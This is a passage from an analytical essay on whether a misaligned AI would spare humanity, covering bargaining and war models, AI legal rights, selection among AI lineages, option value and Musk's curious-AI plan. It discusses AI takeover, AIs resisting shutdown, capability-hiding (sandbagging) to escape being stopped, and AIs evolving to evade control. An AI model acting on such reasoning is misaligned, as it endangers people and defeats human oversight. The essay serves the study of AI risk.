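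The comparison with AI is also imperfect because settlers became readier to fight partly because other people began to bear the cost, whereas an AI that fought people would have to use its own resources. But fighting could take fewer resources as the AI grew stronger, and the American case suggests that it might then stop bargaining. According to *Reservations and Federal Power*, the falling cost of war meant that the United States no longer needed to negotiate treaties, and it forced the tribes onto reservations.

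The settlers also mainly wanted the land itself, not a share of what Native Americans produced on it, and Thompson's tax model doesn't cover that situation. His citation is fair for the decades when fighting was difficult, since the two sides made many agreements with no authority above them. Those agreements gave the tribes little protection once the United States could take the land more easily by force.

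## Bargaining power while the AI needs people, and afterwards

The United States signed treaties with Native American tribes while fighting them was difficult, and stopped when fighting became easier. For similar reasons, an indifferent AI would make deals with people if it might lose a fight, if winning would destroy much of what it wanted, or if it needed something only living people could supply. People's leverage is what they can withhold from the AI or inflict on it, and the trade argument holds as long as they have enough leverage.

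### An AI that might lose

Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to seize resources is most alarming when the AI is sure to get its way. As Shulman argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), it is less alarming when the AI could plausibly defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to win, so it also has less motive to fight. Its choice depends on whether it expects to achieve more by cooperating or by aggression, taking into account what would happen if the aggression failed.

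One can write this comparison as an inequality. If p is the AI's chance of winning, it does better to cooperate when

value of cooperating > p × value of winning + (1 − p) × value of losing

Suppose a paperclip maximiser would make 1,000 units of paperclips if it defeated humanity, none if it lost and people switched it off, and 300 if it kept the peace. With a 20 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 200 units from a fight, so it keeps the peace. With a 50 per cent chance, it can expect 500, so it attacks. The two options have the same expected value at 30 per cent.

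People can raise that threshold by offering the AI more for keeping the peace. If they offered 600 units, it would need a better than 60 per cent chance of victory before it attacked. Shulman suggests that people could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what the AI gains from cooperation and from successful aggression. He also suggests building AIs that people could satisfy with few resources. If an AI had no use for more than 310 units, it would prefer a certain 300 to a 95 per cent chance of victory.

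This reasoning doesn't require the AI to care about people, or even to want their labour, since the 300 units might be what it could make if people left it alone. But people are safe on this reasoning only while the AI has real doubts about winning. If the paperclip maximiser had a 99 per cent chance of winning, people would have to let it have more than 990 of the 1,000 units.

### Why a deal can be better than a war for both sides

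Even an AI that is likely to win a war may prefer a settlement, because war destroys resources. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give an example in which people and AIs are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40 per cent.

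Barnett expects AI to push wages below subsistence eventually, but he is more hopeful about human survival, partly because he thinks compromise usually takes fewer resources than war and trying to take over the world is especially risky. Someone might expose the plan before it was ready, and the risk grows with each ally the AI has to recruit. Theft and fraud would also be poor strategies for a paperclip maximiser of roughly human ability, because people would catch it and switch it off, and it could then make no more paperclips. If the law allowed it to own property and sell its labour, it could instead take a job and spend its wages on paperclips.

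Barnett thinks that far more capable AIs might also respect the law. They would want a stable legal order so they could make long-term plans. Each generation of AIs would also know that better ones would soon make it obsolete, so it would have a reason to oppose any rule that let the strong rob the obsolete. Barnett doesn't think peace is certain, and has put the chance that a misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5 per cent, assuming that AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution arrives this century.

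The losses from war make some settlement possible, but they also limit what people can get from it. The top row of the table shows Salib and Goldstein's example, and the other rows extend it to AIs that are more likely to win.

| AI's chance of winning | Resources a war would destroy | Share the AI expects from war | Share people expect from war | Most the AI would concede to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
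| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% | 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 79.2% | 0.8% | 20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 98.01% | 0.99% | 1.99% |

In every row, some settlement is better than war for both sides, as Barnett's argument requires. In the last row, though, people get less than 2 per cent of all resources, while farming alone now occupies about a third of the world's land. If an AI could win with almost no risk or damage, it might offer people only a painless death in return for not resisting. Both sides might prefer even that to war, so people wouldn't necessarily survive a settlement.

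Barnett replies that as people become easier to eliminate, an AI also has less reason to eliminate them. People without power would seldom interfere with an AI's plans, just as hunter-gatherers seldom interfere with anyone else's plans today. This is a good answer to the fear that an AI would kill people in self-defence, but it doesn't help if the AI wants their land and energy, as an AI with an open-ended goal would. An AI's fear of becoming obsolete itself wouldn't necessarily protect people either, because AIs could agree to spare outdated AIs without including humans.

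### Rights for AI systems

At present, an AI couldn't take the job Barnett imagines for it. The law treats it as its owner's property, so it can't keep wages or enforce a contract. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that this makes conflict much more likely. A company has good reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI has good reason to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone.

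| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both sides would be better off at peace than at war. But if people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking, and if they attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by not attacking. The same is true for people, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each.

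Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to lose. Promising not to switch it off is also unreliable. In one version of their model, such a promise raises an obedient AI's payoff to 1,500 and leaves people with 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000, and people do better by putting it to work than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000. But if an unopposed attack were worth only 3,999, people couldn't give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. The AI might also doubt that people would keep their promise once they could gain by breaking it.

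Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI might supply the cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power for its own goal. Each exchange would benefit both sides, and the prospect of many more could make peace worth more than victory. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it. Peace would still depend on trust, because a side that expected an attack would do best to attack too. Salib and Goldstein think that granting these rights could signal that people intended to cooperate.

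Their proposal is for AIs of moderate power, which they define broadly. It excludes the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans, nor face any risk" in destroying them. They expect few AIs to be that powerful. Such an AI would have to win quickly and with little loss, before people could destroy the resources it wanted, as retreating armies have burned their own crops. Or it would need to have so much time, energy and computing power that it never had to choose between tasks.

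Salib and Goldstein also accept that trade could fail if an AI were short of something people need to live, such as energy. They suggest that a powerful AI might solve this by building fusion reactors, after which it would be short of computing power instead. This would help people only until the AI had built enough chips to use up the extra energy, which is the long-term possibility that Korinek and Suh raised.

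### How much the AI would pay for help

Salib and Goldstein compare peace with war, but people could be at peace and still be much worse off than before AI. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, a preprint from November, Mohseni (2026) asks when a peaceful bargain would leave people better off. He uses "mutualism" to mean a relationship in which both sides do better than they would without each other, as when bees feed on the flowers they pollinate.

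In his model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources, with a share x going to people and 1 − x to the AI. The AI's capability κ is how much of its goal it can achieve per unit of resources. Its productivity reaches κ only if people get enough to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ of κ. This fraction measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can do nothing without people to 1 if it doesn't need them at all.

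An indifferent AI achieves κ(1 − x) if it gives people enough to keep helping it, and κθ if it takes everything and works alone. It therefore gains from the arrangement only when

κ(1 − x) > κθ, that is, when x < 1 − θ

The AI's capability, κ, cancels out because it multiplies both what the AI can achieve with people and what it can achieve alone. An AI with θ = 0.7 would give people up to 30 per cent of the resources whether κ was 10 or 1,000. An extremely capable AI could therefore still have a strong reason to trade, if it depended on people for something essential.

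Whether 30 per cent is enough depends on what people can do with it. Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands compared with before AI. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. The share that gives them the same welfare now is

x_h = 1/s

If the technology AI provides makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need a share of only 0.2 to be as well off as before. The AI will give them more than that only if θ is below 0.8, assuming that maintaining the help it relies on takes a share of no more than 0.2. If maintaining that help took 0.3, θ would have to be below 0.7.

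Noah Smith's argument from comparative advantage shows at most that people add something. In this model, that means θ is below 1. But on these figures, people end up better off than before AI only if they account for more than a fifth of what the AI could achieve with all the resources and their full help. If θ is 0.85, the AI will give them at most 0.15. Their welfare would then be about 0.53, or 17 per cent lower than before AI, even though the bargain was peaceful and both sides preferred it to no bargain.

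An AI that depends heavily on people can still give them little. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, it will give them only what keeps them working or what they could get if negotiations failed, whichever is greater. Suppose a share of 0.05 keeps people working and they would be even worse off without an agreement. Their welfare would then be about 0.22, roughly a third of its level before AI, even if the AI could achieve nothing without them.

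These results concern welfare rather than survival, because the model has no level of resources below which people die. People living under Thompson's taxing AI could survive for centuries and still fail Mohseni's test, so a failure in his model doesn't imply extinction.

### After the AI stops needing people

People who have nothing to offer the AI may still be able to hurt it. Let γ be the amount that a failed negotiation would cost the AI, as a fraction of everything it could achieve with all the resources at full productivity. A fully independent AI then gets κ(1 − γ) from conflict and κ(1 − x) from leaving people a share x, so it will leave them any share smaller than γ. If people need 0.2 to be as well off as before, γ must be above 0.2. When the AI is only partly independent, the two kinds of leverage add up, and people need

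1 − θ + γ > x_h

Capability matters here too, because γ is the damage people can do as a fraction of the AI's possible output. If people can do 30 units of damage to an AI with κ = 100, then γ is 0.3, which is enough. If κ rises to 1,000 and the damage stays the same, γ falls to 0.03. A fully independent AI that makes concessions to keep the peace would also do better if people didn't exist, so Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism, even though the AI may keep people comfortable.

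If people can neither help the AI nor hurt it, they depend on its caring about them. In Mohseni's model, the AI gives a weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own goal. Leaving people a share x_h costs a fully independent AI κx_h of its own goal and gives people a welfare of 0.632. For both sides to be better off than they would be without each other, α must be greater than

κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632)

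With x_h = 0.2, this lower bound rises quickly with capability.

| Capability κ | Lower bound on α |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.760 |
| 100 | 0.969 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |

These numbers depend on the units used to measure human welfare and the AI's goal, and nobody knows how to compare the two, so the last figure does not mean "99.7 per cent aligned". Mohseni relies only on the trend towards 1, which follows if the AI's use for resources grows without limit while the share people need does not shrink as fast. If κ rose from 10 to 100 but people could also get ten times as much from each unit of resources, x_h would fall from 0.2 to 0.02 and the bound would stay at 0.760. The trend also disappears if the AI's goal is satiable.

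Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that people will lose their leverage as AI becomes more capable, because AI will depend less on them, bargain more effectively and suffer proportionally less from any damage they do. His argument relies heavily on these assumptions, since capability alone doesn't affect the condition for trade. He expects AI to stop depending on people when it can do all human work and robots can make everything that computing requires, but he allows that people might keep finding new tasks that AI needs them to do.

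He also allows an exception for an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything from people. If it stopped trading with them, they would be as well off as before AI, though no better. But an AI could make them worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

In biology, very unequal partners sometimes stay together. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They have survived inside much larger cells for as long as those cells have needed them. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. Domesticated animals survive on different terms, because people control how they breed. Mohseni points out that people who hope to remain partners of AI usually hope to avoid that position.

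### Promises that a growing AI can't make

People might try to secure good terms while the AI still needs them, but an AI whose power is growing may have no reason to keep those terms later. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell used this commitment problem to explain wars between states. A rising power can't credibly promise to honour today's agreement once it is stronger, so a declining rival may prefer to fight while it still can.

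Mohseni applies the idea to the choice of whether to let AI develop further. Suppose that stopping now would leave people and the AI with 50 units each, while continuing would produce 1,000 in total. The AI could give people 100 and keep 900, which would leave both sides better off. But once it was stronger, it could give them 10 and they would have to accept. If people foresee this, they will stop development and both sides will lose the gains. A promise the AI couldn't break would solve the problem, but it is difficult to build one that will still bind an AI able to outthink whoever enforces it.

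An AI that can rewrite itself might solve the problem by changing its own goal. If a paperclip maximiser expects people to switch it off, it could make more paperclips by permanently giving human welfare some weight, since it would then survive. This works only if people can verify the change and the AI can't reverse it. Bargaining would then have saved people by making the AI care about them before they lost their leverage.

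People also need to know when they are about to lose their leverage, and the AI may have a reason to hide this. Suppose people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable. Mohseni shows that if hiding its ability takes little effort and is hard to detect, every highly capable AI does better to appear weak, even one that cares a good deal about people, as long as such AIs aren't too common. Hiding ability would then not be evidence of bad intentions, and tests of ability would fail when people most needed them. He cites research showing that language models can already deliberately underperform on such tests when someone sets them up to do so.

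Barnett doubts that commitment problems and mutual ignorance, which often cause wars between states, would be serious obstacles between people and AI. Goldstein has argued in separate work that they would be unusually serious. Goldstein's view seems more plausible if AI improves quickly, because terms that suit both sides one year may suit only the AI a few years later. Barnett's view is easier to defend if progress is slow or the AI remains dependent on people, because each side then has more time to learn whether the other keeps its word.

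### Competition on both sides

Several AIs might bid against each other for human help. In Mohseni's model, this competition can raise the human share only as far as 1 − θ, because beyond that point an AI would do better to let its rivals have the help. However many AIs compete, they will offer people at most a tenth of the resources if θ is 0.9, and nothing if θ is 1. Copies of the same AI might also bargain as one party instead of competing. Thompson's "market for theft" has the same limit.

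People can weaken their bargaining position by competing with each other. If an AI can get the same help from any of several groups, they will undercut each other until none earns more than it would without a deal, even if the AI badly needs the help. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of advanced chips, could keep its leverage long after everyone else had lost theirs. Humanity might then be better off on average while most people were worse off, unless the small group chose to share.

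Competition among AIs could also favour the ones that care least about people. Suppose an AI that cares about people leaves them 20 per cent of the resources it controls, while an indifferent one leaves them nothing. If AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, the indifferent ones will gradually displace the others unless someone penalises them. The average penalty has to exceed 20 per cent of their resources, so if monitors catch only half of the indifferent AIs, they must confiscate more than 40 per cent from each one they catch.

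The risk is greater if the monitors are AIs, because fewer of them will do the job properly as indifference spreads. If the average penalty would be 40 per cent with only trustworthy monitors, then in Mohseni's model indifferent AIs die out when they make up less than half of the population and take over the population when they make up more than half.

### AIs that need people after a failure

Competition may not favour indifferent AIs in the long run if they sometimes need rescuing, even if they multiply faster in ordinary times. Lo and Zhao (2026) examine this possibility in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft dated 18 November. In their model, a behaviour spreads when the AIs that show it are more likely to be copied, so the AIs don't have to bargain or even understand that they depend on people.

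In the model, a lineage is a family of AI systems that share the same trained weights and infrastructure. A fault in either can disable many of them at once, and people do much of the work of restoring them. An AI that spends some of its resources on people multiplies more slowly in ordinary times, but it is more likely to recover after a failure if people prefer to restore AIs that have helped them.

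A calculation with invented figures shows how this can be enough. Suppose that in three years out of four, selfish AIs triple in number while helpful ones double. In the fourth, a shared failure strikes, and people then restore 80 per cent of the helpful AIs but only 10 per cent of the selfish ones. Over four years, the selfish AIs multiply by 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.1 = 2.7, and the helpful ones by 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 6.4. The helpful AIs come to dominate even though they grow more slowly in most years. In Lo and Zhao's model, the most successful lineage may combine both kinds of behaviour.

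This result holds only if people can tell with reasonable accuracy which AIs have helped them, because AIs that get restored anyway gain nothing by helping. It also requires that AIs still depend on humans for repairs. If selfish AIs in the example learned to restore 60 per cent of their own number, they would multiply by 16.2 over the four years, while the helpful ones would multiply by at most 8, even if they lost none of their number in the failure.

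Lo and Zhao find that evolution can undermine both requirements. AIs may invest in repairing themselves, and as they become more numerous, people's limited help will reach a smaller proportion of them. People also have to spend time and money finding out which AIs deserve help, but everyone benefits when AIs behave well, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. As fewer people do it, AIs have less reason to be helpful, which makes the work less worthwhile for those who still do it.

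Shutting down or restricting every AI that seems selfish doesn't help much either. Lo and Zhao find that if people judge behaviour imperfectly and punish it harshly, the AIs that spread may be those best at looking helpful or escaping control. Penalties have to be strong enough to discourage selfishness but not so strong that deception becomes the better strategy. Even if people get this balance right, the good behaviour may gradually disappear once they lift the restrictions.

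Selection can also favour some helpfulness, but not enough to keep people alive. In the model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow and selfish activity makes it shrink. Both effects increase with the number of AIs. If AIs can grow without people, a shrinking human population can repair fewer of them, so helping people becomes less worthwhile. This may speed up the decline until nobody is left.

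If AIs can't restore themselves, a smaller human population means fewer repairs, so the AIs also decline after each failure and do less harm. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, AI therefore can't drive the human population to zero, even if selection doesn't make AIs helpful enough for people to flourish. An AI that could reason about its situation would also have a motive to keep enough people alive to repair it, but only until it could do the repairs itself.

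## Human experience as a source of information

An AI that could do all its own work and repairs might still have something to learn from people. Few would dispute the experience argument's first premise, that the AI would be uncertain about facts relevant to its goal. The later premises, about how much people could teach it and what resources that would take, are harder to defend.

### When information is worth having

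The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do because it can learn something before it acts. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has to choose between two factory designs. The old design yields 100 units of paperclips for certain. The new one yields 200 if a certain alloy holds up and nothing if it fails, and the AI thinks the alloy has a 40 per cent chance of holding. With nothing more to go on, it picks the old design, because the new one has an expected yield of only 80. If it could find out about the alloy first, it would choose the right design every time and expect

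0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140

The information is worth the difference between 140 and 100, or 40 units.

Now suppose the AI can ask a human metallurgist, who is right about such alloys 80 per cent of the time. If it follows her advice, it can expect 120 units, so her advice is worth 20. But suppose it can also settle the question with a laboratory test that uses up 15 units. Testing leaves it with an expected 125, which is better than relying on the metallurgist even if asking her uses up nothing. It could still ask her first and skip the test whenever she expects the alloy to fail, but that raises the expected yield only to 125.4. Once the AI has a good test, her advice is therefore worth only 0.4 units.

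The experience argument is right that free information can't make such an agent expect to do worse, but the gain may be tiny, and it is zero if no answer would change what the agent does. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, so a program that can look up the answers has nothing to learn from a grandmaster about those positions. A paperclip maximiser might never run out of useful questions in mathematics or engineering, but it would keep people for their experience only if they could help answer those questions and it couldn't get the answers using fewer resources.

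### What people know and what they have yet to learn

People have experience from the lives they have already led, and they would gain more by living on. About eight billion people with an average age of 33 have roughly 264 billion years of experience between them, and they add eight billion years, or about 3 per cent, every year. About 60 million people die each year, and if their average age is 70, some 4 billion years of experience are lost with them. Leaving people to live out their lives is therefore a poor way to store what they know. An AI that wanted the experience people already have would have a reason to record it quickly, whether or not it meant to keep anyone alive afterwards.

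Under the harsher policy that Arbital proposes, the archive of brains would preserve the information people already have, and simulations would replace the new information they would produce by living. Simulation has a large advantage over living people because the AI could choose situations relevant to paperclips, while living people spend most of their time on sleep, meals and errands. The AI could also start a simulation just before the moment that interested it and run it a thousand times with one detail changed, which it couldn't do with a living person, who meets each situation only once.

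However, a simulation can show only what follows from the assumptions built into it. If the AI had a mistaken theory of how metals wear, its simulated engineers would learn the same mistake. To correct the theory, it would need evidence from the real world. Living people could provide some, but instruments and experiments would usually suit its questions better. People are harder to replace as evidence about people, and perhaps about evolved minds in general. An AI that expected to meet aliens might want such evidence, as a participant in the early online discussion suggested.

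### When eight billion people count as a hundred

The experience argument draws much of its appeal from the number of people alive and the variety of their lives. But if the AI wants to estimate a single quantity from what people tell it, most of them will add very little. People have similar brains and senses, learn from one another and live on the same planet, so they tend to make some of the same mistakes. Averaging more answers removes the mistakes that differ from person to person and leaves the shared ones. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, then n people give as accurate an average as this number of independent observers:

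n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table shows the result for two correlations chosen for illustration.

| People consulted | Equivalent independent observers, ρ = 0.01 | Equivalent independent observers, ρ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 9,901 |
| 8,000,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

However many people the AI consults, they provide no more information than 1/ρ independent observers, where ρ is the correlation between two people's errors. If ρ is 0.01, so low that the errors would seem almost unrelated, the first thousand people provide 91 per cent of the information that all eight billion could. Even if ρ is a hundred times lower, a million people provide 99 per cent.

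This calculation is about averages and doesn't cover rare discoveries. If one person in a billion knows some valuable fact, a random sample of a thousand people has a one in a million chance of including anyone who knows it, while the full population of eight billion almost certainly includes someone who does. An AI looking for such facts would have reason to consult everybody, but once it had done so, it would have what it wanted from existing human knowledge.

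The flow of future discoveries is a better reason to keep a large population. Suppose one person in a billion makes a discovery each year worth 5 billion units to the AI. Each person's chance of making one is then worth an average of 5 units a year, which the AI would compare with what else the same land and energy could yield. It might do better by keeping only the people most likely to discover something, though chance discoveries often come from people nobody would have picked. It might also get more unexpected discoveries from simulated minds designed to be unlike one another. Nobody knows whether variety planned by an AI would produce as many discoveries as the unplanned variety of human lives. The argument from rare discoveries therefore remains open, but it depends on how valuable those discoveries are, not just on whether they are possible.

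### Reading out a brain

Nobody can yet make the archive that the harsher policy requires. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, made from images of a dead brain cut into very thin slices. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also doesn't record memories, which probably depend on the strength and chemistry of the connections as well as on where they run.

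An AI that killed everyone before it could read brains would lose whatever people had never said or written down. If it expected that knowledge to be valuable, it would have a reason to wait. In the meantime, it could question people, watch them work and record as much as possible. It could also preserve the brains of the dead, by freezing them or treating them with chemicals, and read them once it had learned how. It therefore wouldn't necessarily have to keep people alive to retain the knowledge it hadn't yet extracted. But it would have to be confident that preservation kept the details it wanted, and to check this it would probably need some living people for comparison, though far fewer than eight billion.

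### What a simulation would use

Based on the estimates of the brain's computation that Restrepo cites, matching one brain would take 10 to 1,000 of the chips in the earlier cropland calculation, which would use 10,000 to 1 million watts. A living body runs on about 100 watts, so with today's chips a person needs much less power than a simulation of one.

But the AI would have to give up more than those 100 watts to keep someone alive, since solar panels on the field that feeds one person could supply about 23,000 watts. The table compares the power a simulation would use with the power the body uses and the power the field could supply.

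| Operations a second in a brain | Power needed with today's chips | Gain in chip efficiency needed to match the body's 100 watts | Gain needed to match the field's 23,000 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10,000 watts | 100 times | none |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000,000 watts | 10,000 times | about 43 times |

The assumed chip performs 10¹² operations per joule. To match the body's power use, it would have to perform 10¹⁴ per joule on the lower estimate or 10¹⁶ on the higher one. Such efficiency is physically possible, because the brain uses only about 20 watts and so exceeds it on either estimate. It is much less certain how long an AI would take to build chips that good.

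These figures may understate what a faithful simulation needs. Reproducing a particular person might take more computing power than matching a brain's abilities, especially if the fine chemistry of the brain matters. The AI might also have to simulate a body and its surroundings. The calculation also leaves out the resources needed to build the chips.

An AI that keeps humans as a source of information needs only the observations that bear on its goal, and much of what a person does would be irrelevant to it. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) suggests that a curious AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. The simulated people could be as crude as the inhabitants of the computer game SimCity, who have little more than traffic preferences. The AI wouldn't care whether they were conscious, and for many questions a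 statistical model of human behaviour might be enough.

The AI could also stop a simulation as soon as it had its answer. A human body running on 100 watts for 80 years uses enough energy for today's chips to run about 290 one-day brain simulations on the lower estimate, or about three on the higher one. If the AI wanted to know how people react to a particular event, even three well-chosen days might teach it more than one ordinary life.

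### Keeping what can't be remade

A cautious AI might answer that it can't yet tell which observations it will need. It can still replace people later if they turn out to be useless, but it can't bring them back if it destroys them and then finds that they knew something important. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, made this argument about the natural environment. It showed that when a decision can't be reversed and better information may arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called option value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

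Suppose an AI could gain 10 units in each of two periods by replacing everyone now, or 20 in all. There is a 10 per cent chance that people hold information worth 150 units in the second period, and by then the AI will know whether they do. If it had to decide now and for good, keeping people would be worth 15 units on average, so it would replace them. But if it can wait, it keeps people through the first period and replaces them in the second only if they turn out to be useless:

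0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 10 = 24

Waiting is now better than replacing everyone immediately. Of all the replies to the harsher policy, this one best suits an indifferent AI, because it requires only a small chance that people are useful, and doesn't depend on the AI being kind or on people having bargaining power.

The information in human experience is a much weaker reason to keep everyone than to keep some people. If one person in a thousand would preserve the same information, the AI could keep that fraction as a reserve and replace everyone else at once. Its expected total would rise from 24 units to about 35. The size of the reserve would depend on what the AI was trying to preserve. For human genes, 5,000 people chosen at random would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing a given variant that makes up a thousandth of all copies of its gene. To preserve cultures too, the AI might keep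 up to a thousand speakers of each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. That would be at most 7 million people, or less than a tenth of 1 per cent of humanity.

Such a reserve would take up little of the AI's resources. At 2,000 square metres of cropland each, 7 million people would need about 14,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Northern Ireland. Keeping part of the Earth habitable while using the rest, or building a habitat elsewhere, would probably take more resources than the cropland. Either would still take very little compared with the energy of the Sun, so even a small chance of learning something valuable might justify it.

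How long the reserve lasted would depend on how quickly the AI resolved its doubts. Each year of study would leave it with less to learn and better evidence about whether the rest was worth learning. It might also learn to grow people from stored genetic material and bring them up using recorded languages and customs. If it had tested this and trusted the result, it could kill the people in the reserve without permanently losing humans as a source of information. An AI that doubted its records might still keep a few thousand people for a very long time.

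Waiting also means that the AI permanently loses the sunlight it fails to collect. This loss is slight if the AI keeps a small reserve but much larger if it keeps a whole planet of people, and an AI with an open-ended goal would take the difference into account.

### Elon Musk's curious AI

The best-known version of the experience argument comes from Elon Musk. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he proposed making AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. He also preferred curiosity to programming an AI with morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He offered the idea only as the best he could come up with.

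Musk wants curiosity to be a final goal, so that the AI values learning for its own sake. In a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats*, he named curiosity about deeper truth and an appreciation of beauty as the goals of Grok, xAI's model. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, is curious only as a means. It investigates something when the answer might lead to more paperclips, and it stops when further study would use up more than it was likely to gain. Musk's plan therefore doesn't fail just because people have little to teach anyone about paperclips. But an AI with his goal would still look for the most interesting use of the resources people live on, which might not be leaving them in peace.

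Astral Codex Ten points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest once it understood people, or find a species it had designed more interesting. A forum post, *maximal curiousity is not useful*, adds that such an AI might leave poverty in place to see what people do in extreme conditions, or stop some people from ageing to watch a society with an immortal elite. These are guesses about what an AI would find interesting, and one can make more hopeful ones. Naturalists learn things from wild animals that they could never learn from caged ones, so an AI might prefer to study free people, though their freedom would then depend on its research interests.

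Curiosity is also hard to define in a way that favours people. By some mathematical measures of complexity, random noise is more complex than a human being, because no description of it can be much shorter than the noise itself. An AI that valued this kind of complexity might replace people with noise. Researchers have seen a similar problem on a small scale in simulated agents rewarded for finding surprises. An agent exploring a maze may stop in front of a screen showing random images, because it never learns to predict them.

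Training could distort the goal in other ways. Astral Codex Ten imagines developers who reward an AI for seeming curious and end up with one that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. While it was weak, it would explore jungles and icy moons, which would please its developers. Once it was powerful, it might prefer to empty the solar system, because it would then know the position of everything that remained. The example is deliberately extreme, but the problem is real, because the same behaviour during training can fit several different goals.

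Musk returned to the subject in October 2026, in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson. According to 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese translation, he argued that a curious AI would want to support humanity to see what it becomes. But he also thought that an AI a million times smarter than people would probably not care about them. He compared people's position to that of chimpanzees, which people mostly leave alone in their habitat. Both remarks could be true if the AI were interested in people but didn't care how they fared, which is what his critics fear. The comparison isn't very reassuring, since chimpanzees are endangered, partly because people clear their forests.

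In the same interview, Musk considered whether people already live in a simulation. If they do, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* quotes him as saying, "any simulations that are boring will be truncated", so the most important thing is not to be boring. If a curious AI followed the same rule, people would survive only as long as it found them interesting.

In an interview with the journalist Liel Leibovitz on 1 December 2026, Musk gave a more practical reason for keeping people. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* reports that he questioned whether a digital superintelligence would be resilient enough to remain reliable, and suggested that people could serve as a safeguard because they cope well with conditions on Earth. This reason doesn't depend on the AI being curious, and it resembles the motive an AI would have to keep people who could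 repair it. Like option value, though, it would justify keeping only a reserve of people.

Musk also wants copies of human knowledge on the Moon, Mars and in deep space, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the December interview. Such copies would help people rebuild after a catastrophe, but the more complete they were, the less an indifferent AI would lose by getting rid of humans.

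## Whether AI systems still need new human data

Developers build language models from text that people wrote, so some of the records an indifferent AI would want already exist. A modern form of the experience argument holds that because AI is made from human data, it will go on needing the people who produce it. Today's leading language models are made from human data, but the claim that AI will keep needing people is a prediction, and whether it holds depends on whether AI could learn enough from its own output or directly from the world.

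### When models learn from other models

The best-known experiment supporting the prediction tested what happens when machine-made text replaces human text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model predict the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next model on these predictions instead of the articles. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

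They measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so a lower score is better. OPT-125m scored 115 on the articles before the extra training and 34 after training on the real text. Training on generated text raised the score by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when every generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

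When models learn from other models' output, rare facts tend to disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one text in a thousand, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates a thousand texts to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact. If none does, and the successor learns only from those texts, the fact is permanently lost. Including the original articles in the training data helps because they can restore facts that an earlier generation lost.

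OPT-125m is tiny by current standards, and the method of generating text favoured likely continuations, which may have sped up the loss of unlikely ones. Still, Shumailov and colleagues reasonably argue that real data about people will become more valuable as AI-generated text fills the internet. Their remedy is access to the original data, which an archive could also provide.

### Keeping the old data

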